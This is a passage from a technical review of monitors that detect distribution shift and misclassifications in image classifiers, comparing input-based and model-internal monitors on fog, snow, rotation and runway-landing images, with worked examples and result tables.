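W contains the layer's weights, and J contains the slopes of its activation function. With the common ReLU function, which replaces negative values with 0, each slope is 0 or 1, so a small change either passes through a neuron or disappears. The weights can shrink or enlarge the change. If a corruption darkens two neighbouring pixels by 0.1 each, a neuron with weights of 1 and −1 cancels the change, while one with weights of 1 and 1 doubles it to 0.2. A late layer can therefore change more than an early one, even though it contains no more information about the corruption. The approximation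 is accurate only for small corruptions.

Measurements on real networks don't show a steady decline in sensitivity to corruption with depth. *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation* (2020) compared the activation statistics of ResNet-50 on clean ImageNet with those on 95 corrupted versions and found the largest differences in the first and final layers. The paper attributes this to the first layers registering superficial changes, such as brightness and contrast, and the final layers registering higher-level changes. *Self-Supervised Dynamic Networks for Covariate Shift Robustness* (2020) retrained a ResNet-26 on corrupted CIFAR-10 images, one block at a time, and found that early layers were more sensitive. Neither study measured how well a monitor could tell clean images from corrupted ones at each layer.

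Karmacharya and colleagues tested this by computing SAID's score separately at several layers of a vision transformer. Images from ImageNet-C were easier to detect at earlier layers, as the argument predicts. But for ImageNet-R, which contains drawings, toys and other renditions of familiar classes, the final layer gave the best results. The complete activations of an earlier layer must contain at least as much evidence of this change of style, since they determine the final layer, but the change was easier to detect with this score after the network had processed the image further.

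A monitor can also fail when the activations it reads contain strong evidence of a shift. In BROAD, snow moved the activations of the transformer's first block closer to the clean average, so a Mahalanobis monitor that flagged large distances usually scored snowy images as less shifted than clean ones. Reversing that monitor's score would have given an AUROC of 0.93, higher than the 0.85 from the last layer.

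The type of corruption matters too. *Tracking the Discriminative Axis* (2026) tried to tell familiar classes from unfamiliar ones when both sets of images were corrupted. Noise damaged the results more at deeper layers, while motion blur and brightness changes did more damage at earlier ones. These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that each layer filters out more of the noise, although the experiment did not test whether corruption itself could be detected.

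Mariani and colleagues provide better support for the argument. They shrank the same photographs to CIFAR-10's size in several ways, some of which left jagged noise in the small images. A Mahalanobis monitor that averaged over layers detected the noisy versions much more easily than the smooth ones, while the softmax monitor's results changed far less. They suggest that the noise has little effect on the output layer because that layer is trained to identify the class, which is still recognisable. However, the monitors differ in both the layers they use and their scoring method, so the comparison can't show which made the difference.

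### Evidence that reaches the outputs

Corruption often makes classifiers fail, which is an objection to the argument. A classifier can't change its label for an image unless its logits change, so a corruption that lowers accuracy must change the outputs. In BROAD, ResNet-50 mislabelled nearly all the noisy images, although a low-pass filter should remove noise. ResNet-50's highest softmax value also separated the noisy images well from clean ones.

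Despite the objection, a monitor that reads only the classifier's logits could miss a harmful corruption. Suppose a fault gives every image of class A the logits of a typical clean image of class B, and vice versa. If the two classes are equally common, the classifier gets all these images wrong, but the overall distribution of its logits stays the same, so the monitor can't detect the fault. Real corruptions usually lower the classifier's confidence as well. In *Exploring Covariate and Concept Shift for Detection and Calibration of Out-of-Distribution Data* (2021), the AUROC of a basic classifier-based score for motion blur rose from 0.59 at the mildest severity to 0.73 at the worst.

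Corruption can also change a classifier's late activations without changing its label. Yang and colleagues zoomed in on a photograph of an ostrich, and a ResNet-50 remained 98% confident that it was an ostrich. They tested three newer monitors on the photograph: the energy score, ReAct, and ViM, which combines the logits with a measure of how far the penultimate activations deviate from their usual directions. Before the zoom, all three scored the photograph as more normal than over 99% of images from new classes. Afterwards, the energy score rated it more normal than 84% of those images, while ReAct and ViM rated it more normal than about 61%.

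One photograph is weak evidence, but the appendix to *ImageNet-OOD* reports a similar test on many. The test sets each monitor's threshold to flag 75% of images from new classes, then counts how many correctly classified images from familiar classes the monitor also flags. The last column below, which is not from the paper, estimates how far the corruption moved the scores, assuming that the clean and corrupted scores follow bell curves of equal width.

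| Monitor | Clean images flagged | ImageNet-C images flagged | Implied shift in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | 18.0% | 53.6% | 1.0 |
| Energy | 19.3% | 67.4% | 1.3 |
| ReAct | 27.1% | 73.5% | 1.2 |
| Mahalanobis | 59.0% | 91.7% | 1.2 |
| Nearest neighbour | 57.8% | 92.3% | 1.2 |
| ViM | 22.2% | 85.3% | 1.8 |

The Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour monitors flag over 90% of the corrupted images, partly because their thresholds also flag more than half of the clean ones. By the estimate in the last column, ViM responds most strongly to corruption and the softmax value least. This fits the idea that the penultimate layer contains evidence that the softmax outputs lack. But all six monitors respond clearly to corruption, even on images the classifier still gets right.

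*ImageNet-OOD* mainly examines what detectors designed for new classes actually detect. Yang and colleagues hand-picked 31,807 images from 637 new classes to look as much like ordinary ImageNet photographs as possible. They then used a separate network to match groups of these images with groups from ImageNet-R that were about equally far from the training images. At similar distances, the energy score, ViM and ReAct detected ImageNet-R's altered style better than the new classes. The result depends somewhat on the separate network, since another network might produce different matches.

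Similarly, in a direct comparison averaged over 13 networks, the nearest-neighbour monitor rated a sketch of a familiar class as more unusual than a photograph of a new class about 74% of the time, while the softmax monitor did so 54% of the time. Yang and colleagues conclude that modern detectors are more sensitive to covariate shift than to semantic shift.

Mariani and colleagues reached much the same conclusion in a different way. Some images in their test datasets showed the same classes as CIFAR-10 and others didn't. Changes in training that made a monitor better at detecting one group tended to make it better at detecting the other. They infer that the monitors rely on how the images look, not on their classes. This evidence is weaker, because better features could improve detection of each group for separate reasons.

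The two studies show that model-internal monitors can detect some covariate shift, which a strong version of the argument would rule out. Neither study tested an input monitor, so they can't show which kind is better.

Sensitivity to covariate shift also varies between datasets. Gokhale, Feinglass and Yang, in *Covariate Shift Detection via Domain Interpolation Sensitivity* (2022), tested a ResNet-18 on changes of style, such as photographs to cartoons. The energy score and ODIN were much worse at detecting these changes than the plain softmax value. They got better results by blending each test image with 16 training images in small steps and measuring how the softmax value of the originally predicted class changed. Evidently, a classifier's response to altered copies of an image can reveal a shift that its response to the image alone does not.

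### Why less information can give a better monitor

Input monitors may not detect corruption better than monitors that read a classifier's late layers, even if those layers contain less evidence of it. The data-processing inequality compares only the best possible monitor of each kind, and designing one requires knowing how shifted images are distributed. Engineers usually have only clean images, so they build monitors that flag any large departure from normal.

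Suppose an image has 3,072 independent features, each with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and a shift raises one of them by 2. An engineer who knows which feature to watch can detect the shift with an AUROC of 0.92. One who doesn't know might sum the squares of all the features and flag large totals. Clean images average 3,072 on this score, with a standard deviation of about 78, and the shift adds only 4 on average, so the AUROC is about 0.51, barely better than chance.

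Now suppose a classifier reduces the image to ten of these features, including the one that shifts. The same sum of squares has an average of 10 on clean images and a standard deviation of about 4.5, so adding 4 raises it by almost one standard deviation. The AUROC rises to about 0.70, although the classifier has discarded 3,062 features. If the ten features don't include the shifted one, the AUROC is 0.5.

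Input monitors have serious difficulty detecting light fog or a little snow, because photographs differ from each other far more than either one changes a photograph. A classifier removes some of this irrelevant variation, but it may also remove the evidence of the shift. Batch tests on raw pixels have the added difficulty of allowing for thousands of separate comparisons.

The cleanest way to study this trade-off would be to apply the same score to the pixels and to each layer of one classifier. Nobody seems to have published such a comparison for single images under fog, snow or rotation. SAID's layer-by-layer results come close but leave out the pixels. For batches, Rabanser and colleagues applied the same tests to pixels and softmax outputs. With 1,000 images, the softmax outputs did better with KS tests, but the pixels did slightly better with MMD. The data-processing inequality alone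 would not explain why the better source of evidence depended on the test.

A monitor should detect a shift well if the shift causes a change in the numbers it reads that is large relative to their normal variation, and if that change moves its score toward an alarm. Whether the numbers come from the image or the classifier matters only through its effect on these two conditions.

### Fog, snow and rotation

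If this explanation is right, input monitors should differ widely in how well they detect fog. Fog lowers contrast, so a contrast monitor should detect it easily unless the clean images already vary a lot in contrast. Monitors that flag high reconstruction error or low likelihood should often miss fog, because fog can lower reconstruction error and raise likelihood. A model-internal monitor should detect fog when it disrupts recognition, and less easily when the classifier still recognizes the images correctly.

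The results mostly agree with the predictions. The VAE and Glow's plain likelihood failed to detect severe fog, and fog-like over-exposure barely changed the confidence of NASNetAlarge, an accurate classifier. In the benchmark by Ferreira and colleagues, ALOOC did worse than chance on foggy traffic signs, as expected for a monitor that flags high reconstruction errors, but its success with fog on CIFAR-10 doesn't fit that explanation. None of these studies compared a contrast monitor with a model-internal monitor on fog, so the prediction about contrast monitors is untested.

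Snow adds sharp marks and covers parts of the object, so both kinds of monitor should detect heavy snow. Light snow should be easier to detect from the image than from the classifier, especially if the clean images are plain. ResNet-50's energy score did detect heavy snow well. ALOOC detected snow on tightly cropped traffic signs but not on the more varied photographs in CIFAR-10, which also fits this explanation. However, the explanation gives no reason to expect CovariateFlow's poor results on snow, which arose partly because snow tended to raise the likelihood on one dataset and lower it on the other.

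Rotation should favour model-internal monitors, because a classifier trained on upright photographs has features that depend on orientation, while rotating an image barely changes its brightness and contrast. This advantage should shrink if the training data included rotated copies. ResNet-50's confidence responded to 90-degree rotations even on single images. In batches, softmax outputs detected medium rotation, translation and zoom more often than an untrained encoder did, although the two were paired with different statistical tests. However, in the 2021 benchmark, the box monitor and ODIN detected rotation at best little better than chance. LeNet's weak features, the choice of thresholds or a very small rotation could each explain that result.

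## Detecting a shift and detecting a wrong prediction

Most of the results so far measure how well a monitor separates shifted images from clean ones. But a car's designers may care more about how well it detects misclassified signs, and a monitor can be excellent at one and poor at the other.

Suppose a classifier receives 1,000 foggy images and labels 900 of them correctly. A monitor that flags all 1,000 misses no shifted images, but it rejects 900 correct labels to catch 100 wrong ones. Now add 1,000 clean images, of which the classifier labels 950 correctly. Monitor A flags every foggy image and no clean ones. Monitor B flags 150 foggy images, including 80 that the classifier got wrong, and 60 clean images, including 35 that it got wrong.

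| | Monitor A | Monitor B |
|---|---|---|
| Foggy images missed | 0 of 1,000 | 850 of 1,000 |
| Clean images flagged | 0 of 1,000 | 60 of 1,000 |
| Wrong answers caught | 100 of 150 | 115 of 150 |
| Correct answers rejected | 900 of 1,850 | 95 of 1,850 |
| MCC for detecting fog | 1.00 | 0.15 |
| MCC for detecting wrong answers | 0.09 | 0.61 |

Monitor A detects fog perfectly, but Monitor B catches more errors and rejects about a tenth as many correct answers.

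The goal also affects what the monitor should read. If one classifier classifies a foggy sign correctly and another misclassifies it, an input monitor gives the sign the same score in both cases, so its decision can be right for only one classifier. A model-internal monitor can treat the two cases differently.

### Errors as the target

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, argue that researchers should judge safety monitors by the errors they catch. Two of the four authors had also worked on the 2021 benchmark. They call the set of images that a classifier labels correctly its *model scope*. If f(x) is the classifier's label for image x and Ω(x) is the correct label, the ideal monitor is

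$$m_f^*(x)=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } f(x)=\Omega(x)\\ 1 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

where 1 means an alarm. This monitor depends on f, so replacing the classifier changes which images it should flag.

They object to shift detection partly because it's hard to say where a shift begins. They brightened CIFAR-10 test images by increasing amounts, and the accuracy of a ResNet-34 fell from 93.7% to 80.4%, 55.2% and 37.9%. After the smallest increase, the classifier still gets four out of five images right, so it isn't obvious whether a monitor should flag them.

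Even if everyone agreed on the boundary, detecting the shift perfectly would not detect the errors perfectly. The accuracies above show this if we mix 10,000 clean images with 10,000 brightened ones and flag exactly the brightened ones. (The counts are arithmetic from the published accuracies.)

| Brightness factor | Errors on brightened images | Share of all errors caught | Share of alarms that catch an error |
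|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,960 | 76% | 20% |
| 3 | 4,480 | 88% | 45% |
| 4 | 6,210 | 91% | 62% |

The perfect shift detector always misses the classifier's 630 errors on clean images, because it flags only shifted images. At the mildest brightness level, four out of five of its alarms are for images the classifier labeled correctly.

Guérin and colleagues simulated this kind of perfect detector in 54 tests, using 27 sets of shifted images with two classifiers each. The shifts were new classes, adversarial attacks, and covariate shift (changes in brightness, blur and pixelation). Every alarm on a new class is justified because the classifier can't be right, but the detector still missed over 7% of the classifier's errors in most of the new-class tests. It missed a larger share under covariate shift and attacks, where it also rejected many correct answers.

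They then compared six real monitors in the same 54 tests: the box monitor, Mahalanobis distance, maximum softmax and energy, and the last two again with ReAct. How the monitors compared depended on the goal. For example, the box monitor caught the largest share of errors but not the largest share of shifted images. This is good evidence that a ranking for one task can't replace a ranking for the other. However, all six monitors read the classifier, so the experiment doesn't show how well input monitors catch errors. For every monitor except the box monitor, they also used the threshold with the best F1 score, which an engineer could not find without labelled test images.

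The error-based view also led to a small improvement in the box monitor. The ResNet-34 mislabelled 127 of its 50,000 training images, and these tend to be outliers that stretch the boxes. Leaving such images out raised the average share of errors caught from 75% to 77%, while the share of alarms that were justified stayed at about 68%.

### When a better classifier makes the shift harder to detect

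Averly and Chao, in *Unified Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (2023), propose nearly the same definition. Their "model-specific" monitor should accept an image if the classifier labels it correctly and reject it otherwise, whether the image is clean, shifted or from a new class. They argue that a fixed rule for covariate shift will be wasteful or risky, because a strong classifier can correctly label images that a weak one can't.

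They tested this with an ordinary ResNet-50 and a version from CLIP, a system trained on a large, varied collection of captioned images. They set the softmax monitor to accept 95% of clean ImageNet images, then gave it four sets of shifted images of familiar classes.

| Shifted images | ResNet-50: correct | ResNet-50: accepted | CLIP: correct | CLIP: accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 (newer photographs) | 72.4% | 93.9% | 59.5% | 95.4% |
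| ImageNet-Sketch | 24.1% | 65.7% | 35.5% | 78.4% |
| ImageNet-R (drawings, toys and other renditions) | 36.2% | 71.6% | 60.6% | 92.3% |
| ImageNet-A (photographs chosen to cause errors) | 0.0% | 81.5% | 22.8% | 89.5% |

On ImageNet-R, the monitor flags 28% of the images with ResNet-50 but only 8% with CLIP, so it detects the shift much less well with CLIP. But CLIP labels far more of these images correctly, so the monitor should accept more of them. It still accepts too many. It accepts 92.3% of the images, and CLIP labels only 60.6% correctly, so at least about 32% pass with a wrong label.

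Averly and Chao also compared how well five model-internal monitors separate correct from incorrect answers. The softmax monitor generally did best, ahead of newer methods such as energy and ViM. In *ImageNet-OOD*'s tests on corrupted images, ViM responded most strongly to the shift and softmax least. The two studies used different kinds of shift, but the reversal makes sense. Training rewards a classifier for giving the correct class a high softmax value, so this value should be related to the classifier's mistakes. A monitor that responds to any unusual activation will also flag many odd-looking images that the classifier gets right.

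They also report that more accurate classifiers make it easier to identify the correct answers among shifted images. Part of this improvement comes from the metric, F1 with correct answers as the positive class, which rises with the classifier's accuracy even if the monitor accepts everything. On ImageNet-R, such a monitor would score 0.53 with ResNet-50, which is right 36.2% of the time, and 0.75 with CLIP, which is right 60.6% of the time.

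### SENA and eight transformations

Ferreira, Guerin and colleagues, in *SENA* (2023), built a monitor for wrong predictions that learns from the classifier's mistakes in training. For each class, they do the following:

1. Record the penultimate activations of the training images, separating those the classifier labelled correctly from those it got wrong.
2. Keep a small set of the most typical correct examples.
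3. Measure the distances among these examples and between them and the wrong ones.
4. Set the threshold from the range where the two groups of distances overlap, at the mean plus one standard deviation.

For a new image, SENA averages the distance to the stored examples of the predicted class and raises an alarm if the result exceeds the threshold.

The researchers applied eight transformations to CIFAR-10 and SVHN and tested five monitors on ResNet classifiers. They counted an alarm as correct only if the classifier's label was wrong. The table gives the MCC for four of the monitors, with CIFAR-10 first and SVHN second.

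| Transformation | Box | Softmax | Energy | SENA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation by 25 degrees | 0.43 / 0.45 | 0.37 / 0.31 | 0.34 / 0.43 | 0.38 / 0.27 |
| Brightness | 0.32 / 0.72 | 0.33 / 0.16 | 0.38 / 0.21 | 0.48 / 0.55 |
| Contrast | 0.42 / 0.50 | 0.39 / 0.46 | 0.44 / 0.53 | 0.36 / 0.28 |
| Blur | 0.65 / 0.58 | 0.20 / 0.24 | 0.09 / 0.40 | 0.57 / 0.60 |
| Pixelation | 0.62 / 0.66 | 0.21 / 0.20 | 0.10 / 0.36 | 0.58 / 0.67 |
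| Opacity | 0.39 / 0.55 | 0.46 / 0.31 | 0.44 / 0.47 | 0.43 / 0.29 |
| Saturation | 0.42 / 0.57 | 0.36 / 0.32 | 0.41 / 0.44 | 0.35 / 0.34 |
| Shuffled pixels | 0.37 / 0.53 | 0.33 / 0.29 | 0.33 / 0.43 | 0.56 / 0.39 |

The box monitor did best overall, with an average rank of 1.6 out of five, against 2.5 for SENA. For rotation, all the monitors were moderately useful, and the box monitor led on both datasets. In the 2021 benchmark, its MCC for rotation was at most 0.09. But that benchmark measured detection of rotated images rather than wrong predictions, and it also used a much weaker classifier and set the threshold differently, so it is unclear how much of the difference is due to the change of goal.

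The softmax monitor had the worst average rank here, which seems to contradict Averly and Chao. The way the thresholds were set may explain the difference. Ferreira and colleagues chose the softmax threshold by how well it separated right from wrong answers on the training images. A good classifier makes very few errors on those images, and a threshold based on so few errors may work poorly on new images. Averly and Chao instead set theirs to accept 95% of the clean images that the classifier labels correctly.

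The tests in SENA and in Averly and Chao include no input monitor. Their results can help an engineer choose among model-internal monitors, but they can't show that reading the classifier is better than reading the image for catching errors.

### Why detect the shift at all?

There are several reasons to want an alarm on an image the classifier labels correctly, even if accidents come from its errors.

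A shift alarm can come before the classifier's errors. Suppose fog thickens steadily and halves the image's contrast in ten minutes. With the contrast values used earlier, a clean average of 0.25 and an alarm below 0.15, the monitor raises an alarm after eight minutes. If the fog keeps thickening at the same rate and the classifier begins to fail after 12 minutes, the car has four minutes to slow down. A classifier's confidence can also drop before its labels change. However, some classifiers may fail before the contrast falls to 0.15.

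An input monitor also doesn't depend on the classifier's confidence. ImageNet-A consists of photographs that a classifier had mislabelled with high confidence. ResNet-50 gets none of them right, yet the softmax monitor accepts 81.5% of them. An input monitor could in principle flag such photographs, although it may also accept many of them.

Engineers who have measured 95% accuracy in clear weather can infer little from it about accuracy in fog. The classifier may be right 90% of the time in fog, but they won't know that unless someone has tested it. In *Design, framework and benchmark of safety monitors for black-box classifiers*, Khokhar, Zoppi and colleagues (2026) draw on an earlier survey to distinguish rejecting likely failures from rejecting unknown inputs as a precaution. Their monitor, SPROUT, is meant to catch misclassifications, but they accept that discarding unfamiliar inputs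 is sometimes sensible even if the classifier might have been right.

How sensible it is depends on what happens after a rejection. Khokhar and colleagues point out that a missing answer is easier for the rest of a system to handle than a wrong one. This is true of a car that can stop safely or use another sensor. But if the car can't do without the classifier, rejecting 900 correct answers out of 1,000 could itself be dangerous.

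### Landing an aircraft by camera

Aviation gives this argument a more formal basis. Engineers specify an *operational design domain*, the set of conditions in which a system is supposed to work. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, separate monitoring these conditions from detecting unfamiliar images and from detecting signs of an error. They applied all three to a network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft:

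- The operating-conditions monitor checks the aircraft's position and attitude against a permitted approach path, such as a distance of 0.08 to 3 nautical miles from the runway. It doesn't read the image.
- The input monitor measures brightness, saturation, entropy (how varied the pixel values are) and the amount of edges. It flags an image if any of these is extreme compared with the training images.
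- The model-internal monitor draws boxes around the logits that the network produced for correct detections in training.

The three monitors run in series, so an image must pass the first two before the network processes it. The test set has 2,212 synthetic images of 79 runways that the network never trained on. To create shifts, the researchers added fog, brightness changes, Gaussian noise and two kinds of blur, each at three severities. They scored the monitors on how many errors they caught, how many they missed and how many correct results they rejected, rather than on whether the image had changed.

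Dario and colleagues describe the three kinds of monitor as complementary. One reason, clear from the design of the test, is that they can detect different problems. Adding fog to an image doesn't move the aircraft, so the position monitor can't detect the fog. An aircraft that approaches from an unusual angle in clear weather may produce an image with normal brightness and edges, so the input monitor may miss the unusual angle. If the network fails on a clear image from a permitted position, only the box monitor has a chance of catching the failure.

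The written conditions for this system exclude fog, so an alarm in fog is correct as a check on operating conditions even if the network finds the runway. If alarms are scored by whether the network made an error, the same alarm counts as a loss of availability. Training images can also fall outside the permitted conditions. Only 7,868 of the 12,212 original training images came from within the permitted approach path, and Dario and colleagues removed the others before training so that the network would learn only from conditions it is supposed to work in.

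A practical argument for reading only the image, when the aim is to detect unfamiliar data, is that alarms are easier to diagnose. When a monitor that reads the network's activations raises an alarm, an engineer can't be sure whether the image is unusual or the network has processed a normal one incorrectly. The network can't cause an alarm from a monitor that reads only the image. However, this doesn't make the monitor better at catching the network's errors.

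### A harmless change of angle

Guérin and colleagues suggest a less ambiguous definition of shift, in which a set of images counts as shifted if the classifier's accuracy on it falls below a chosen limit. This definition leads to tests for *harmful shift*, which check whether accuracy has fallen by more than a stated tolerance. They apply to a group or stream of images, not to each image separately.

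The COIL-100 experiment by Rabanser and colleagues shows why such a test is useful. The reference images came from viewing angles between 0 and 175 degrees, and the new images from angles between 180 and 355 degrees. The two-sample tests correctly detected the shift, and found no difference when the angles were shuffled together. But the classifier was about as accurate on the new angles as on the old ones, so an engineer who retrained it because of the alarm would have wasted the effort.

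Rabanser and colleagues use their domain classifier to find out whether a shift is harmful. They obtain true labels for the images that it most confidently identifies as new, and check the monitored classifier's accuracy on those images. They found by this method that the medium level of rotation, translation and zoom on handwritten digits was harmful.

They report needing 100 to 1,000 times fewer labels than images, so a batch of 10,000 images might need between 10 and 100 labels. With 50 labels and a true accuracy of 90%, the standard error is about four percentage points, so the labels can reveal a collapse in accuracy but not a small decline. The chosen images are also the least typical, so the classifier may do better on the rest of the batch.

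### Disagreement among classifiers

*Detectron* (Ginsberg and colleagues, 2023) needs no labels for the new images. Saragih, Cao and Balaji explain in *Flows and Diffusions on the Neural Manifold* (2025) that engineers train further versions of the deployed classifier to agree with it on familiar images but disagree with it on the new ones. This is hard when the new images resemble the familiar ones, because changing the answer for one clear stop sign tends to change it for others. If the new images are foggy, a version can often change its answers on them without affecting those on clear images.

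Suppose the new versions disagree with the original on only 4 of 50 held-out clean images, but on 30 of 50 foggy ones. This suggests that the training data don't determine the answers for foggy images, so the original classifier may be unreliable on them. According to Saragih and colleagues, Detectron outperforms comparable methods when there are fewer than 100 new images.

However, the original classifier might label all 50 foggy images correctly even though another version could have learned different answers. Without labels, no test can rule this out, because the same images and predictions are compatible with both high and low accuracy. Detectron therefore assumes that classifiers often mislabel the images on which they can easily disagree.

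### A few true labels and many synthetic ones

Prediction-powered risk monitoring avoids this assumption by using some true labels. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, published the method in February 2026. It uses a second model to produce *synthetic labels* for many images, then corrects their bias with a small number of true labels. In its simplest form, the estimated error rate is

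$$\hat R=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\ell(f(\tilde x_j),\tilde y_j)+\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[\ell(f(x_i),y_i)-\ell(f(x_i),\tilde y_i)\big]$$

Here ℓ is 1 if the classifier's answer differs from the label and 0 otherwise. The first sum covers N images with only synthetic labels ỹ, and the second covers n images that also have true labels y.

Suppose the classifier disagrees with the synthetic labels on 150 of 1,000 foggy images, which gives an estimated error rate of 15%. On another 100 images that also have true labels, it disagrees with the synthetic labels on 14 and with the true labels on ten. The synthetic labels therefore overstate the error rate by about four percentage points, and the corrected estimate is 15 − 4 = 11%.

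The 100 true labels alone would give an estimate of 10% with a standard error of about 3 percentage points. If the true and synthetic labels lead to different verdicts on only four of those images, the combined estimate has a standard error of about 2.3 points. Poor synthetic labels make the estimate less precise but don't bias it. The full method also uses earlier data to adjust how much weight the synthetic labels get.

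Zhang and colleagues repeat this estimate over time. Their monitor raises an alarm when a lower bound on the average error rate since deployment exceeds an upper bound on the original error rate plus the tolerance. The bounds account for repeated checking, so engineers can choose a limit on the probability that the monitor ever raises a false alarm. In the main experiments, this limit was 25%.

One test of the method used a ResNet-32 and CIFAR-10 images that gradually became noisier. Each time step supplied one image with a true label and 15 without. The true error rate passed the limit at step 600. The new method raised an alarm at about step 760, and a monitor that used only the true labels raised one at about step 800. A monitor that used no true labels raised no alarm during the experiment. When the deployed classifier supplied its own synthetic labels and the test used a squared loss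 instead of counting errors, the new method raised an alarm at about step 760, compared with 790 for true labels alone.

The method therefore shortened the delay by about a fifth in the first test. It can be slow to detect a sudden shift because it averages over the whole period since deployment. If a classifier's error rate is 5% for 1,000 steps and then rises to 25%, the average takes another 333 steps to reach 10%, even if every error is known.

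At ten images a second, the 160-step delay in the noise experiment would last more than four minutes, and someone would have to label one image in every 16. This method could suit a company that checks recordings from its cars to decide when to retrain the classifier, but it is far too slow to decide whether a car should act on the classifier's prediction for the sign in front of it.
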